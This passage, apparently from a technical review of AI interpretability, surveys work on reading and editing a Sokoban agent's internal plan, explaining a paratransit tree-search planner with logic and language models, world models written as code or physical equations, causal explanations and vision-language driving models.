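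Another experiment used 200 levels with a corridor that the agent always blocked unless it had extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues edited the network's internal plan to represent either stepping into the corridor or pushing the box aside, and the agent then solved levels it otherwise failed. This is harder to dismiss as a side effect, since random damage is much less likely to help an agent solve a puzzle than to send it on a detour. The effect depended on the layer, and editing the box's direction in layer 2 worked no better than using random vectors.

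In a nine-layer version of the agent, probes read the box plan slightly more accurately in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits meant to redirect a box worked much better in layer 6. An engineer who chose a layer by probe accuracy alone would therefore have edited the less effective one. Unlike Zhang with the learned Atari simulators, the researchers specified the new behaviour in advance and compared their edits with random ones.

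### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another DRC network of the same design, trained for two billion steps, and found that they could read its plan without probes. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a *channel* is one of those numbers across all the squares. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as "path channels". One of these, for example, is high on every square from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions.

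To check the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

With the channels labelled, the researchers could read much of the algorithm from the weights between them:

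1. The input weights mark the first squares of possible paths, next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Those for going straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels, which stop the extension.
4. The same extension weights carry the negative values back along a blocked path and erase it, so that an alternative can grow.
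5. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

The weights in step 2 encode where a pushed box ends up, so training has produced part of a transition model in an agent designed without one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested step 4 by making the negative values at a wall positive. In the level they show, the plan then ran through the wall. Across 512 levels, this change prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels but only 48.9% for the short-range ones, where negative values also have other functions.

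The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because its network finishes planning that route first. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both were missing two squares, the agent took the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter. An observer would say that the agent usually chooses a route because it is shorter, which predicts its choices well but isn't causally faithful.

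Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their results only partly support this. They edited the network at 10,000 moves and counted how often the agent took the action they wanted. For box movements, editing the channels worked in 86.3% of cases and using a probe in 82.5%, a difference within the margins of error. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and using a probe in 20.7%. The probe was clearly worse there, but Bush and colleagues had steered whole routes with probe vectors, so those vectors must overlap with something the agent uses.

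The highest score, 99.7%, came from channels just before the output that hold only the next action. Editing them controls the player's next move very reliably, but it doesn't explain why the player was going to make its original move.

Understanding the weights also led to a repair. On boards much larger than those in training, the path values faded before the two ends met. The network could solve a zigzag level only up to a width of 15 squares, but making the extension weights 20% stronger raised the limit to 25. Much larger increases left the plan stuck in loops. The same structures appeared in four other training runs, but the account doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan.

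### Comparing it with an explicit planner

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared several Sokoban agents by training a separate network to predict all of an agent's next five actions. For MuZero, an explicit planner, the network was right 40% of the time when given only the current board and action, and 87% when also given the most visited line of MuZero's search. Adding the DRC agent's internal activity improved predictions of its actions only moderately, and did not improve predictions of whether it would step on a randomly chosen blue tile. Chung and colleagues suspect that the agent ignores the tile because it doesn't affect the reward, whereas designers can train an explicit model to represent such things anyway.

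This is good evidence that explicit planners are easier to read, but the comparison favours them. The MuZero agent used a model that predicts whole boards, which MuZero's usual model does not do. The DRC agent had trained for only 25 million transitions, a tenth as many as the one Bush and colleagues studied. The prediction task also requires actions in order, which a map of arrows doesn't directly give.

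Moreover, predicting the next five actions tests plan adherence, not causal faithfulness. The DRC agent has better evidence of causal faithfulness because researchers replaced the plan inside its network and the agent followed the replacement, even though nobody had designed the network to form a plan. None of the studies of MuZero, TD-MPC2 or Dreamer described above ran this test on a displayed rollout. An engineer can easily inspect an explicit planner's plan, but still has to test whether that plan produced the action.

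Hidden plans could also be a problem in explicit planners. Bush and colleagues found signs of the same planning in a network with no memory, which refined its arrows from layer to layer. The policy prior in a search program might do something similar and propose moves based on a plan that never appears in the displayed tree. This is a conjecture, but describing the prior as "just a policy" doesn't rule it out.

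### Beyond the grid

Bush and colleagues had to guess the right concepts before testing for them. A failed probe may mean that the agent has no plan, or that it plans with concepts nobody thought of. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) offers some evidence of how hard it is to guess the right concepts. A group of AI agents received a trained DRC network and the research question, without the findings or web access. The group recovered 75.8% of 11 findings on average and did better on probing than on interventions, but did not discover that the agent searches from both ends. Other AI research systems using the same language models recovered 6% to 19%, often because they chose unsuitable concepts early on. The models may have seen the original paper in training, but these low scores suggest that memory alone was not enough.

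Sokoban also makes the guess unusually easy. Each square has its own place in the network's memory, and what happens to a square depends mostly on its neighbours. In Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts that chase the player, Bush and colleagues found little trace of the movement concept that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but the scores were lower, and they report no interventions. The agent seemed to consider several plans at once and often changed large parts of them.

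A car's surroundings are only partly visible and include other people who react to it. A latent state computed from camera images also has no fixed place for each metre of road. Even if engineers found a plan in that latent state, editing the plan might not let them control the car reliably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, warns that an explanation can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. In the Sokoban agent, the best edits to a box's route still failed in about one level in five.

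## Answering questions from a planner's search tree in transit routing

The planner in this section uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to route vehicles for a *paratransit* service, which gives curb-to-curb rides to people who cannot use ordinary buses. It stores the futures it simulates in a search tree whose nodes list vehicle positions, passengers and expected arrival times, so researchers can read them directly instead of extracting them from a network, as they had to with the Sokoban agent's plan. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that answers dispatchers' questions by checking this tree.

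### The routing task

When a trip request comes in, the planner assigns it to one of the vehicles. That vehicle adds the pickup and drop-off to its route where they cost the least travel time, so a fleet of three vehicles gives at most three possible actions. No vehicle may exceed its seats, and no passenger may stay on board longer than a fixed maximum. The reward is

R = w₁ · (share of assigned requests served) + w₂ · Σ(requested − actual pickup time) + w₃ · Σ(requested − actual drop-off time),

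where the w's are weights.

The planner uses the same kind of search as MuZero, but very little of the planner is learned. An and colleagues took their trip data and much of their formulation from *An Online Approach to Solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem* (Wilbur, Kadir and colleagues, 2022), a study done with the transit agency of Chattanooga, Tennessee. The learned part of Wilbur and colleagues' planner is a model of demand. It draws the number of requests in a day from a bell curve fitted to past data, then picks that many trips from the records, favouring those that recur. Engineers supply the road map, the travel times, the time windows and a simple rule for finishing each simulation, which gives every new request to whichever vehicle looks best at that moment. The planner has no policy prior or value network. With three vehicles, it served a median of 87.0% of requests a day,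 against 81.7% for a method that assigns requests without looking ahead.

### Why dispatchers can't just read the tree

The states are readable, but there are far too many of them. *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) describes trees of thousands of simulated futures, in which each node at the end of a branch is based on only a few simulations. Two runs of the search on the same problem can build different trees and choose different actions.

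The numbers in the tree are also easy to misread. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the board game Gomoku. The program chose a move that it had visited 1,111 times and that had an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, although another move had an estimate of 100%. In a position that the program rates as balanced, a perfect score probably comes from a few lucky simulations. A dispatcher who saw similar numbers for two vehicles could reasonably think that the planner had missed the better one.

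### Putting a question into logic

*Computation tree logic* is a formal language for statements about branching futures. Engineers use it to verify software and hardware. Two of its operators are enough to follow the method:

- AG p means that, on every branch, p is true now and at every later point.
- EF p means that, on some branch, p is true now or at some later point.

Suppose it is 5:08 pm and the planner has assigned a passenger to vehicle 3. She wants to arrive at 5:33 and the service allows 15 minutes' delay, so the limit is 5:48. The dispatcher asks whether she will be dropped off too late. The program can answer by checking

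AG (estimated drop-off ≤ 5:48).

In this small tree, the planner has imagined up to two further requests:

| Node | Imagined decision | Her drop-off | On time here? | On time on every branch from here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | She goes to vehicle 3 | 5:38 | Yes | No |
| B, after A | Next request goes to vehicle 1 | 5:38 | Yes | Yes |
| C, after A | Next request goes to vehicle 3 | 5:46 | Yes | No |
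| D, after B | Second request goes to vehicle 1 | 5:38 | Yes | Yes |
| E, after B | Second request goes to vehicle 3 | 5:45 | Yes | Yes |
| F, after C | Second request goes to vehicle 3 | 5:56 | No | No |

The check works backwards from the ends of the branches. The formula is true at B because B, D and E are all on time. It is false at F because F is late, which also makes it false at the earlier nodes C and A. The passenger is therefore late on at least one branch, which is what it means for EF (late) to be true.

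The paper's introduction translates this question as AG (late), while a later section uses AG (on time). Both formulas are false at A because she is late on one branch and on time on the others. A program that warned the dispatcher only when AG (late) was true would therefore give no warning of the possible delay.

### From question to answer

An and colleagues' program offers question templates with blanks, such as "is it expected that [passenger] will be [dropped off] [late]?" The question type determines which requirements the program checks, and the filled blanks supply the variables. Engineers or dispatchers can state other requirements in the same form, for example that a vehicle never carries more people than it has seats, or that a route has a reasonable number of stops. The program then marks each recorded state that breaks a requirement and notes by how much. A second set of templates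 turns the results into English.

In the paper's example, the answer about lateness gives an average delay of 23 minutes, with a range of 19 to 27 minutes, across about 150 simulated futures. According to the answer, the main cause is four other stops, and the vehicle misses the desired time in about 10% of cases.

That percentage is a share of the nodes in the tree, but readers will almost certainly take it for a probability. One of the paper's sample answers even begins "there's a 50% chance". In the small tree, one node in six is late, or 17%. But if 150 simulations passed through A and only three of them reached F, she was late in 2% of simulations. Her risk isn't 2% either, because F is in the tree only because the search tried assigning both later requests to vehicle 3, and the dispatcher can avoid that by sending one of them to vehicle 1. A better answer would separate what depends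 on chance from what depends on the planner's later choices.

To answer a "why not" question about another vehicle, the program first checks whether that vehicle would break a hard constraint. If it wouldn't, the program compares the two vehicles' scores. In one example, the recommended vehicle scores 192 and the alternative 35. The difference in scores is probably the real reason for the choice, because Wilbur and colleagues' planner picks the action with the highest average score. Swapping the two scores would change the assignment, as causal faithfulness requires.

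Some branches of the search tree contain too little information to support an answer. When a dispatcher asks for more about an alternative, the program resumes the search from that branch. In the paper's example, it simulates 74 new scenarios, finds that the passenger would arrive about 33 minutes early in 84% of them, and concludes that the alternative still isn't the best choice. The dispatcher can learn from this whether the planner's decision was good, but the new scenarios can't have been the reason for it, because the program simulated them after the planner had chosen.

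The objection to early arrival also seems inconsistent with the published reward, in which a drop-off 33 minutes early adds 33 · w₃. A positive w₃ would raise the alternative's score, while a negative w₃ would penalise early arrival but reward lateness. Unless the formula contains a misprint, the answer may therefore present as a drawback something that the planner counted as an advantage.

### The survey

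An and colleagues recruited 82 people through a mass email list and an institute's Slack messages. About 40% knew nothing about Monte Carlo tree search, and 73% were unfamiliar with paratransit. Each participant worked through five scenarios, labelled delayed arrivals, early arrivals, alternative plan violations, additional vehicles and prioritising distant vehicles. For each, they saw the planner's decision with three explanations: a map that marked any broken rules, a picture of the search tree with its scores, and the written answers.

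They rated each explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on four statements: that they understood it, that it was satisfying, that it seemed complete, and that it helped them assess the planner's reliability. The written answers had the highest average on all four in every scenario, and their lead was larger among people who didn't know the search method. An and colleagues call the difference significant but do not name a statistical test.

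Participants also rated the written answers by type of question:

| Type of question | Has sufficient detail | Contains irrelevant details (lower is better) | Says how accurate the planner is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a requirement be met? | 4.33 | 2.40 | 3.96 |
| Why not another vehicle? | 4.28 | 2.50 | 3.98 |
| Tell me more about another vehicle | 4.35 | 2.64 | 4.08 |

These differences are tiny compared with the standard deviations, which range from 0.80 to 1.37. The paper describes the "why not" answers as the most detailed, although their overall average is the lowest of the three.

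People seem to prefer the written answers. However, only the written answers let participants choose their own questions, so some of the preference may be for asking questions rather than for logic. Few participants resembled working dispatchers. The survey also recorded only opinions, and nobody had to predict a delay or spot a bad assignment.

The last column of the table is a little worrying. Participants mostly agreed that the answers indicate how accurate the planner is, but the sample answers never compare a predicted arrival with a real one. They report how often an event occurred in the simulations, which participants apparently took as evidence of the planner's accuracy.

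### Letting people ask in their own words

Templates limit what a dispatcher can ask. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, use a language model to sort each question about a decision into one of 26 types and write the matching logic for the checker, guided by examples for that type. Ordinary code then computes the evidence from the tree, and a language model writes the answer. For general questions about paratransit or the search method, the system instead retrieves passages from a 3,000-word knowledge base.

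The researchers wrote 620 questions, each with the correct logic and a reference answer, and ran each question three times. To measure factual agreement they used FactCC, an automatic classifier that judges whether one text is consistent with another. Llama 3.1 alone passed on 26% of first attempts, and on 68% with the logic system. GPT-4o alone passed on 42%, and the system with a GPT-4 model on 72%. If any of three attempts could count, the system passed on 83% with Llama and 81% with GPT. (The percentages fit a total of 520 questions, or 20 for each of the 26 types, so they probably leave out the general questions.)

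A dispatcher usually reads only the first answer, and more than a quarter of first answers failed. The improvement over standard language models is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't say whether those models were given the search tree, which they needed to answer reliably.

FactCC compares texts, so the score measures agreement with what the researchers wrote about the tree and only indirectly with the tree itself. The researchers had the correct logic for every question but report no separate score for the model's translation of questions into logic. This omission is important because if the model turns "too early" into "too late", the checker will correctly answer the wrong question, and the dispatcher sees only the answer.

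A fuller version, *LogiEx* (2026), lets users set their own conditions, which start a new search. In its user studies, practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives.

### Dropping the logic

Someone has to write new formulas and variables whenever the task changes. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tried to avoid this by giving a language model the recorded tree statistics directly. Their system works like this:

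1. The language model identifies the type of question and the state, action or path it concerns.
2. A rule-based check, with a person involved, decides whether the tree contains enough evidence.
3. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node.
4. The language model writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risk figures.

The test used FrozenLake, a small grid game in which an agent crosses slippery ice and tries not to fall into holes. The model identified the right state in 20 of 21 questions but the right action in only 15. The evidence check was correct every time.

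Lu and colleagues checked whether the final answers mentioned the agent's decision, the risk, and the action the user had asked about. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check that applied. These checks are weaker than a test of factual agreement, because an answer can mention the risk and still get it wrong. Lu and colleagues call their test an initial check.

An explanation can pass such a check and still mislead, as one of their examples may. Asked why the agent went left, the system answers that Left had the best average value, −0.733 over 363 visits, compared with −0.761 for Right. It also says the agent rejected Right because of its high risk of 60.0%, but Left's risk was 58.4%. If each simulation scored either +1 or −1, the standard error of Left's average would be about 0.036, which is more than the gap of 0.028, so the two moves may have been nearly tied. Risk probably wasn't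 a separate reason for the choice either, since it affects a standard search only through the values.

### Rare branches and real streets

Both kinds of system are limited by the tree. AG covers every branch that the search recorded, not every possible future. Wilbur and colleagues' planner keeps at most ten actions per state, out of about 10²² in their version of the task, where vehicles can also swap passengers. It looks 20 requests ahead, so a late drop-off after those requests cannot make the formula false.

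The number of simulations also matters. Suppose a passenger is on time in all n simulations of a branch, and the simulations are independent. The largest risk of lateness p compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 2% for 150 simulations and about 45% for five. The checker would return "yes" for both branches. These figures are rough because a tree search steers its simulations towards promising actions, so they are not really independent. An answer should at least include the number of simulations that support it.

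Resuming the search helps with rare branches, but every new simulation uses the same travel times. Wilbur and colleagues assumed free-flowing traffic in most of their experiments, but they also built a congested version of the city with speeds 30% lower on average. At those speeds, the passenger's 30-minute ride in the small tree above would take about 43 minutes and end at 5:51. She would be late at every node, but a checker using the original travel times would still report that she is on time on every branch from B.

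When Wilbur and colleagues gave their planner the congested travel times, it served fewer requests, but its service rate fell less than those of the methods they compared it with. So the planner performs fairly well in traffic when its travel times account for congestion. That experiment doesn't measure how far the planner's predicted arrival times are from real ones, and An and colleagues didn't measure this either.

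The demand model is based on trips from the first half of 2021, so a clinic that opened later would be missing from every simulated future.

A formula can also check only what the planner's state contains. The state in An and colleagues' planner does not record whether a van that arrives early has anywhere to wait, so the van could have to circle the block even if a dispatcher asked about every requirement on the list and got a "yes" each time. A later routing system by a team that includes two of the same researchers accounts for curb space, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers win Best Paper Award at IEEE SmartComp 2026* (2026).

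## World models written as code or physical equations

Dispatchers could question the transit planner because engineers had described its states in terms of vehicles, passengers and arrival times. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions …* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that models should be readable wherever their decisions can do serious harm.

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. People often explain such a model by building a simpler one that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation can't be fully faithful, because a perfect and readable copy would make the original unnecessary. If the copy agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the original in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. She concludes that the model making the decision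 should itself be readable.

A planner that displays its own rollouts avoids part of this objection, because it shows the rollouts themselves rather than an imitation. But people can read a latent rollout only through a decoder or a probe, which is a second model with its own errors. For instance, Guei and colleagues' decoder could not show the ball in Breakout, although MuZero played the game well.

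Rudin argues, against a common objection, that readable models are often no less accurate than black boxes when the data come in tables with meaningful columns. In her best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and criminal record predict rearrest about as well as a secret commercial score used in American courts. Her argument is weaker for camera images, which have no such columns. A readable driving model would need a neural network to find the other cars in the image, and that network would be a black box. People may also be able to read every line of a long program and still not understand what it does.

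### A program that a language model writes

WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) present in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, learns a model in the form of a Python program. It works like this:

1. The agent acts, at first at random, and records each state, action, next state and reward.
2. A language model (GPT-4) writes one function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward.
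3. The agent checks the program against every recorded transition. If a prediction is wrong, the language model repairs the code.
4. The program must also be optimistic, which means that at least one sequence of actions has to reach the goal according to the program. If none does, the language model revises the code again.
5. A planner finds such a sequence and the agent carries it out. Either the agent reaches the goal, or a prediction fails and the agent returns to step 2 with a new record.

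Under the optimism rule, a plan in a deterministic world with S states reaches either the goal or a false prediction in fewer than S actions. Each false prediction rules out programs that fitted all the earlier records. Tang and colleagues prove that the agent finds a correct program within S × (K + 1) actions, where K is the largest number of records that each rule out something the others don't. With 100 states and K = 10, the limit is 1,100 actions. In one grid game, the agent learned a correct model in at most 100 actions, while a standard model-free method had failed after 300 million.

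WorldCoder also learned the rules of Sokoban within 50 actions, for about $15. GPT-4's training data probably covered the game already, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, but GPT-4 solved only 15% of basic levels when it chose the moves itself. WorldCoder failed on levels with five or more boxes because its planner was too weak, although its model was adequate.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that once the program is finished, the agent can act without calling the language model again. A second survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), adds that code gives the same output every time, so an engineer can replay a prediction exactly. A third, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), calls such models interpretable and verifiable in a way that neural networks can only approximate. That is a fair description of the code, but a program with repeatable output can still make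 wrong predictions about the world.

### Finding an error in four lines

In one of WorldCoder's tasks, the agent has to unlock a door with a key and pick up a box. An early version of its program contained this rule, simplified here:

```
if the action is "move forward":
    target = the square in front of the agent
    if there is no wall on target:
        the agent moves to target
```

An inspector can find the error without running the program, by listing the objects in the game other than walls (a door, a key and a box) and checking what the rule predicts for each. The rule's condition mentions only walls, so it predicts that the agent can walk through all of them, even a locked door.

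The agent had so far only turned on the spot, so no record contradicted the rule. It then planned a route through the locked door and got stuck, and the language model added a check for locked doors. The repaired rule still allowed the agent to step onto the key, which it tried next and failed to do. The inspector's list would have revealed both errors at once.

An even earlier version, which could predict only turns, gave the agent a reward of 1 for every step towards the box. The language model had inferred this incorrect rule from the instruction, and again no record contradicted it. That version would therefore have scored 100% in an accuracy test on the recorded data. The language model corrected the reward rule when it added the rule for moving forward.

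These rules are causally faithful in the sense used for the braking car, because the planner runs them to choose its actions. After the repair, the agent stopped trying to walk through the locked door and went for the key. But Tang and colleagues did not test whether people can find such errors, and a real program has many more lines. WorldCoder also requires a deterministic, fully visible world whose state is already a list of objects. A robot with a camera would need another system to produce that list.

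### From a readable model to a readable policy

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the simulator's source code as a readable world model, so no model has to be learned. They give the code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-6 Astra. Codex reads how actions change the state, writes a policy as a program, tests it and revises it. The finished policy acts without consulting the simulator's code, much as Dreamer's policy acts without predicting future states, but unlike Dreamer's, it is code that people can inspect.

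Zhang and colleagues compared these programs with reinforcement learning on 16 tasks in four families: combat in the video game StarCraft II, coordination between several agents, grid mazes, and simple simulated physics. They also ran Codex without the source code, giving it only a task description and feedback from its attempts. The table shows average scores over three runs for six of the tasks.

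| Task | Model-free learning | Codex without source | Codex with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 6% wins | 93% | 100% |
| StarCraft, 8 Marines against 9 | 95% wins | 79% | 85% |
| Maze with a key and a locked door | 0% solved | 100% | 100% |
| Moon landing without wind | 228 points | 291 | 290 |
| Two-legged walker | 209 points | 236 | 296 |
| Two-legged walker, hard version | −96 points | −28 | −13 |

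With the source code, Codex beat model-free learning on 15 of the 16 tasks, all but the Marines. DreamerV3 beat Codex on both walker tasks. On the locked-door maze, Codex needed 1,789 simulator steps to reach 80% success, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. Zhang and colleagues also tested policies built only from recorded data. In those tests, Codex was well ahead on mazes and kitchen tasks but behind on running robots (an average of 60 against 81 for the best baseline) and on a robot hand (17 against 35).

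Much of the improvement in the table seems to come from the coding agent and not from the readable model. Across the 16 tasks, access to the source raised the score in eight, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. GPT-6 Astra may also have seen the code of these public simulators in training, so it may have known the code even when it was tested without the source. The source helped far more in one of the kitchen tests, where it raised the score from 41 to 96. The recordings showed that the robot had earned a point but not for which object, and the code made it possible to work this out.

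The programs contain rules that a person can check. In one StarCraft battle, a Stalker (a unit that shoots from a distance) retreats if the nearest visible enemy Zealot is within 2.8 units, or within 5.7 units if the Stalker fired in the last few steps. An inspector can see that the 5.7-unit threshold only works as written if the Stalker can see at least that far. When Zhang and colleagues cut the sight range of the units from 9 to 5, the win rate fell from 100% to 6%. They did not test whether this rule caused the drop, but an inspector could have noticed the possible problem before any battle was run.

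Other lines are readable but explain nothing. The Marine program contains a fixed list that gives each of the eight soldiers a place in the opening formation. A reader can see where each soldier goes but not why this order is better than another. Any reason lies in the trial and error that produced the program. Some policies built from recordings aren't readable in any useful sense. One controller for a hopping robot chooses its actions by comparing the current state with 48,000 recorded examples. It is written as code, but its behaviour depends on the examples, so Rudin would presumably count it as a black box.

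For a large maze, Codex used recorded data to fit a small physical equation of roughly this form:

new speed = d × old speed + g × action,

where d describes how quickly the moving point slows down by itself and g how strongly it responds to an action. According to the equation, slowing from 5 units per second to 0.25 takes about 20 steps and 0.48 units of distance, so the controller brakes before each turn. Codex also checked the candidate controllers with g set 10% too high and 10% too low. The chosen one scored 240, against 89 for the best baseline on that maze. An engineer can argue with this equation about a specific point, for example that it doesn't cover collisions with walls.

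### Tying latent variables to physics

Where the input is an image, designers can keep the neural network but force parts of its latent state to represent physical quantities. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, define what this requires. There must be a function v that reads the physical state from the latent state z, and for every latent state

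v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)),

where dyn is the network's prediction and dyn_phys is the true physics. Predicting first and then reading off the speed must give the same result as reading off the speed first and then applying the laws of motion.

Suppose the latent state correctly encodes the braking car's speed as 20 m/s, and the car should slow to 16 m/s after one second on the wet road. If the network's next latent state encodes 15 m/s, the model does not meet the definition, even though a probe would read the current speed perfectly. The definition therefore requires accurate predictions as well as a successful probe.

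Peper and colleagues propose four principles for getting closer to this:

- **Separate the latent state by function.** A driving model could have one part for the car's own motion, one for its motion relative to other vehicles, and one for everything else.
- **Make the latent state change when the physics changes, and only then.** A brighter image should leave the encoded position alone, and moving an object in the image should move its encoded position by the matching amount.
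- **Use every kind of label available.** Exact measurements are best, but training can also use ranges, or the assumption that objects move smoothly.
- **Generate the predicted image in pieces.** A separate small decoder draws each object, because engineers can verify small networks more easily than one large one.

The smoothness assumption adds a penalty equal to the sum of (pₜ − 2pₜ₊₁ + pₜ₊₂)², where p is the position at successive moments. A car moving at a steady 20 m/s has positions 0, 20 and 40 m at one-second intervals, and the penalty is zero. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², the positions are 0, 18 and 32 m and the penalty is 16. A model trained with too much weight on this term could learn to understate hard braking.

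Peper and colleagues tested the principles on Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, measuring how well each model predicted the physical state. The first three principles generally reduced the error, although the second helped less on Cart Pole. The fourth, splitting the decoder, made the decoder 28% smaller on Cart Pole and 78% smaller on Lunar Lander, but raised the average error by 81% and 63%. Peper and colleagues call the image quality comparable, which is reasonable for Cart Pole, but on Lunar Lander a standard measure of similarity to the real image fell from 0.87 to 0.63. The smaller decoders also received the exact physical state as input while the large one did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

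These tests measured only the models' accuracy. No one used the models to understand an agent, and no agent used them to choose actions, so any loss in control performance from using them is unknown.

### Explanations as chains of causes

An engineer may know what every variable means without knowing which ones an action affects. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, IJCAI 2023) presents a method that learns this from data. For each pair of variables, the method tests whether the current value of one helps predict the next value of the other when all the other current values are known. If it does, the method draws an arrow from the first to the second. A small network then predicts each variable only from those with arrows pointing to it, and estimates how strongly each arrow matters under the chosen action.

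To explain an action, the method simulates the next few steps, joins the arrows from step to step, and keeps the paths that lead from the action to a reward. In a StarCraft task where the agent earns a point for each new marine, the method explained why the agent built a supply depot. A depot allows the agent to build barracks, which produce marines, and it also raises the limit on the number of marines. For a contrastive explanation, the user compares this chain with the chain for another action.

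Yu and colleagues tested the arrows in an artificial environment with known causes and deliberately misleading correlations. Their method identified 99.3% of the causal relations correctly. A version that skipped the causal tests and relied only on the networks' estimates got 90.0% right. In the StarCraft task, that version also produced nonsensical causal relations, such as the number of supply depots growing on its own over time.

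On four control tasks, agents trained with the causal model performed about as well as agents trained with ordinary dense networks. Fewer arrows make a causal chain easier to read but give the model less information for each prediction, and Yu and colleagues prove that this reduces accuracy. They also had to choose the variables by hand, reducing hundreds of StarCraft variables to six.

The chains are less faithful than they look, because a separate neural network chooses the actions without using the causal model. Yu and colleagues argue that using one model for both training and explanation brings the explanation closer to the agent's intention. But in their moon-landing example, they fitted the causal model only after the policy had finished training, so its explanations are after the fact, the kind Rudin opposes. They may correctly describe what firing an engine leads to without showing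 why the policy fired it.

Missing arrows are also easy to misread. The StarCraft model had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers earn the money. Yu and colleagues sensibly conclude that the agent had not explored enough to reveal the connection. In the moon-landing model, no variable had an arrow to whether the craft was at rest. They conclude that resting was unimportant to the policy, but too little data would explain the missing arrows equally well.

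### Proofs that rely on the model

If a model consists of code or equations, a computer can try to prove things about it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) builds a general proposal on this idea, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead establish only that the probability of harm stays below some limit.

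The main objection to the proposal is that a proof about a model protects people only as far as the model is right. For example, the earlier proof that the braking car stops within 45 m did not protect the car on the wet road. Peper and colleagues raise the same problem for their own method. They write that engineers still need to measure the gap between the model and the real world before they can offer guarantees, and they leave this open.

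The proposal partly answers the objection by calling for world models that represent their own uncertainty, rather than requiring a single exact prediction. If the car's model allows any deceleration of 3.5 m/s² or more, the verifier has to cover the worst case, a braking distance of 400/7 ≈ 57 m. The car must then brake earlier than it needs to on most days, but the proof now holds on the wet road. An inspector can also see the figure of 3.5 m/s² and ask where it came from, which nobody can do when the assumption is spread over thousands of network weights.

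The proof would still fail on ice. If the true deceleration is 1 m/s² and the car starts braking at 57 m, it is still doing 19 m/s after one second, while the model allows at most 16.5 m/s. A monitor that compares predictions with measurements would detect the error then, but the obstacle would be only 38 m away and the car would need about 180 m to stop.

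## Driving models that state a reason before they steer

Some driving models write a reason for their next action before they steer, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." They are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take in images and text and produce both text and movements. By August 2026, people had downloaded one family of these models, Alpamayo, more than 600,000 times, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*.

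Each of these models is a policy that writes a sentence before it acts. It has no separate component that predicts what the pedestrian will do if the car keeps going, and it does not score stopping against swerving. The sentence is therefore not a rollout, and a user who asks why the car didn't swerve has no rejected alternative to look at. Researchers can still test the sentence's claim that the car stops because of the pedestrian.

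### From camera images to a sentence and a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of these models in detail, and the model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), gives the sizes of the public version. It works like this:

1. The model receives four recent frames from each of four cameras, the car's last 16 recorded positions, and any text command. An encoder cuts the images into patches and turns them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
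2. A language model with 8.2 billion parameters, called the backbone, reads all the tokens and writes the reason one token at a time.
3. A second network with 2.3 billion parameters, the action expert, starts from random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. It improves them in five or ten small steps.
4. Simple equations of motion turn these values into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

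Each step of the action expert has the form

new values = old values + δ × v(old values, observations, reason),

where v is the correction that the network predicts and δ is the step size. In NVIDIA's timing test, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, and writing a reason of 40 tokens took 70 of them.

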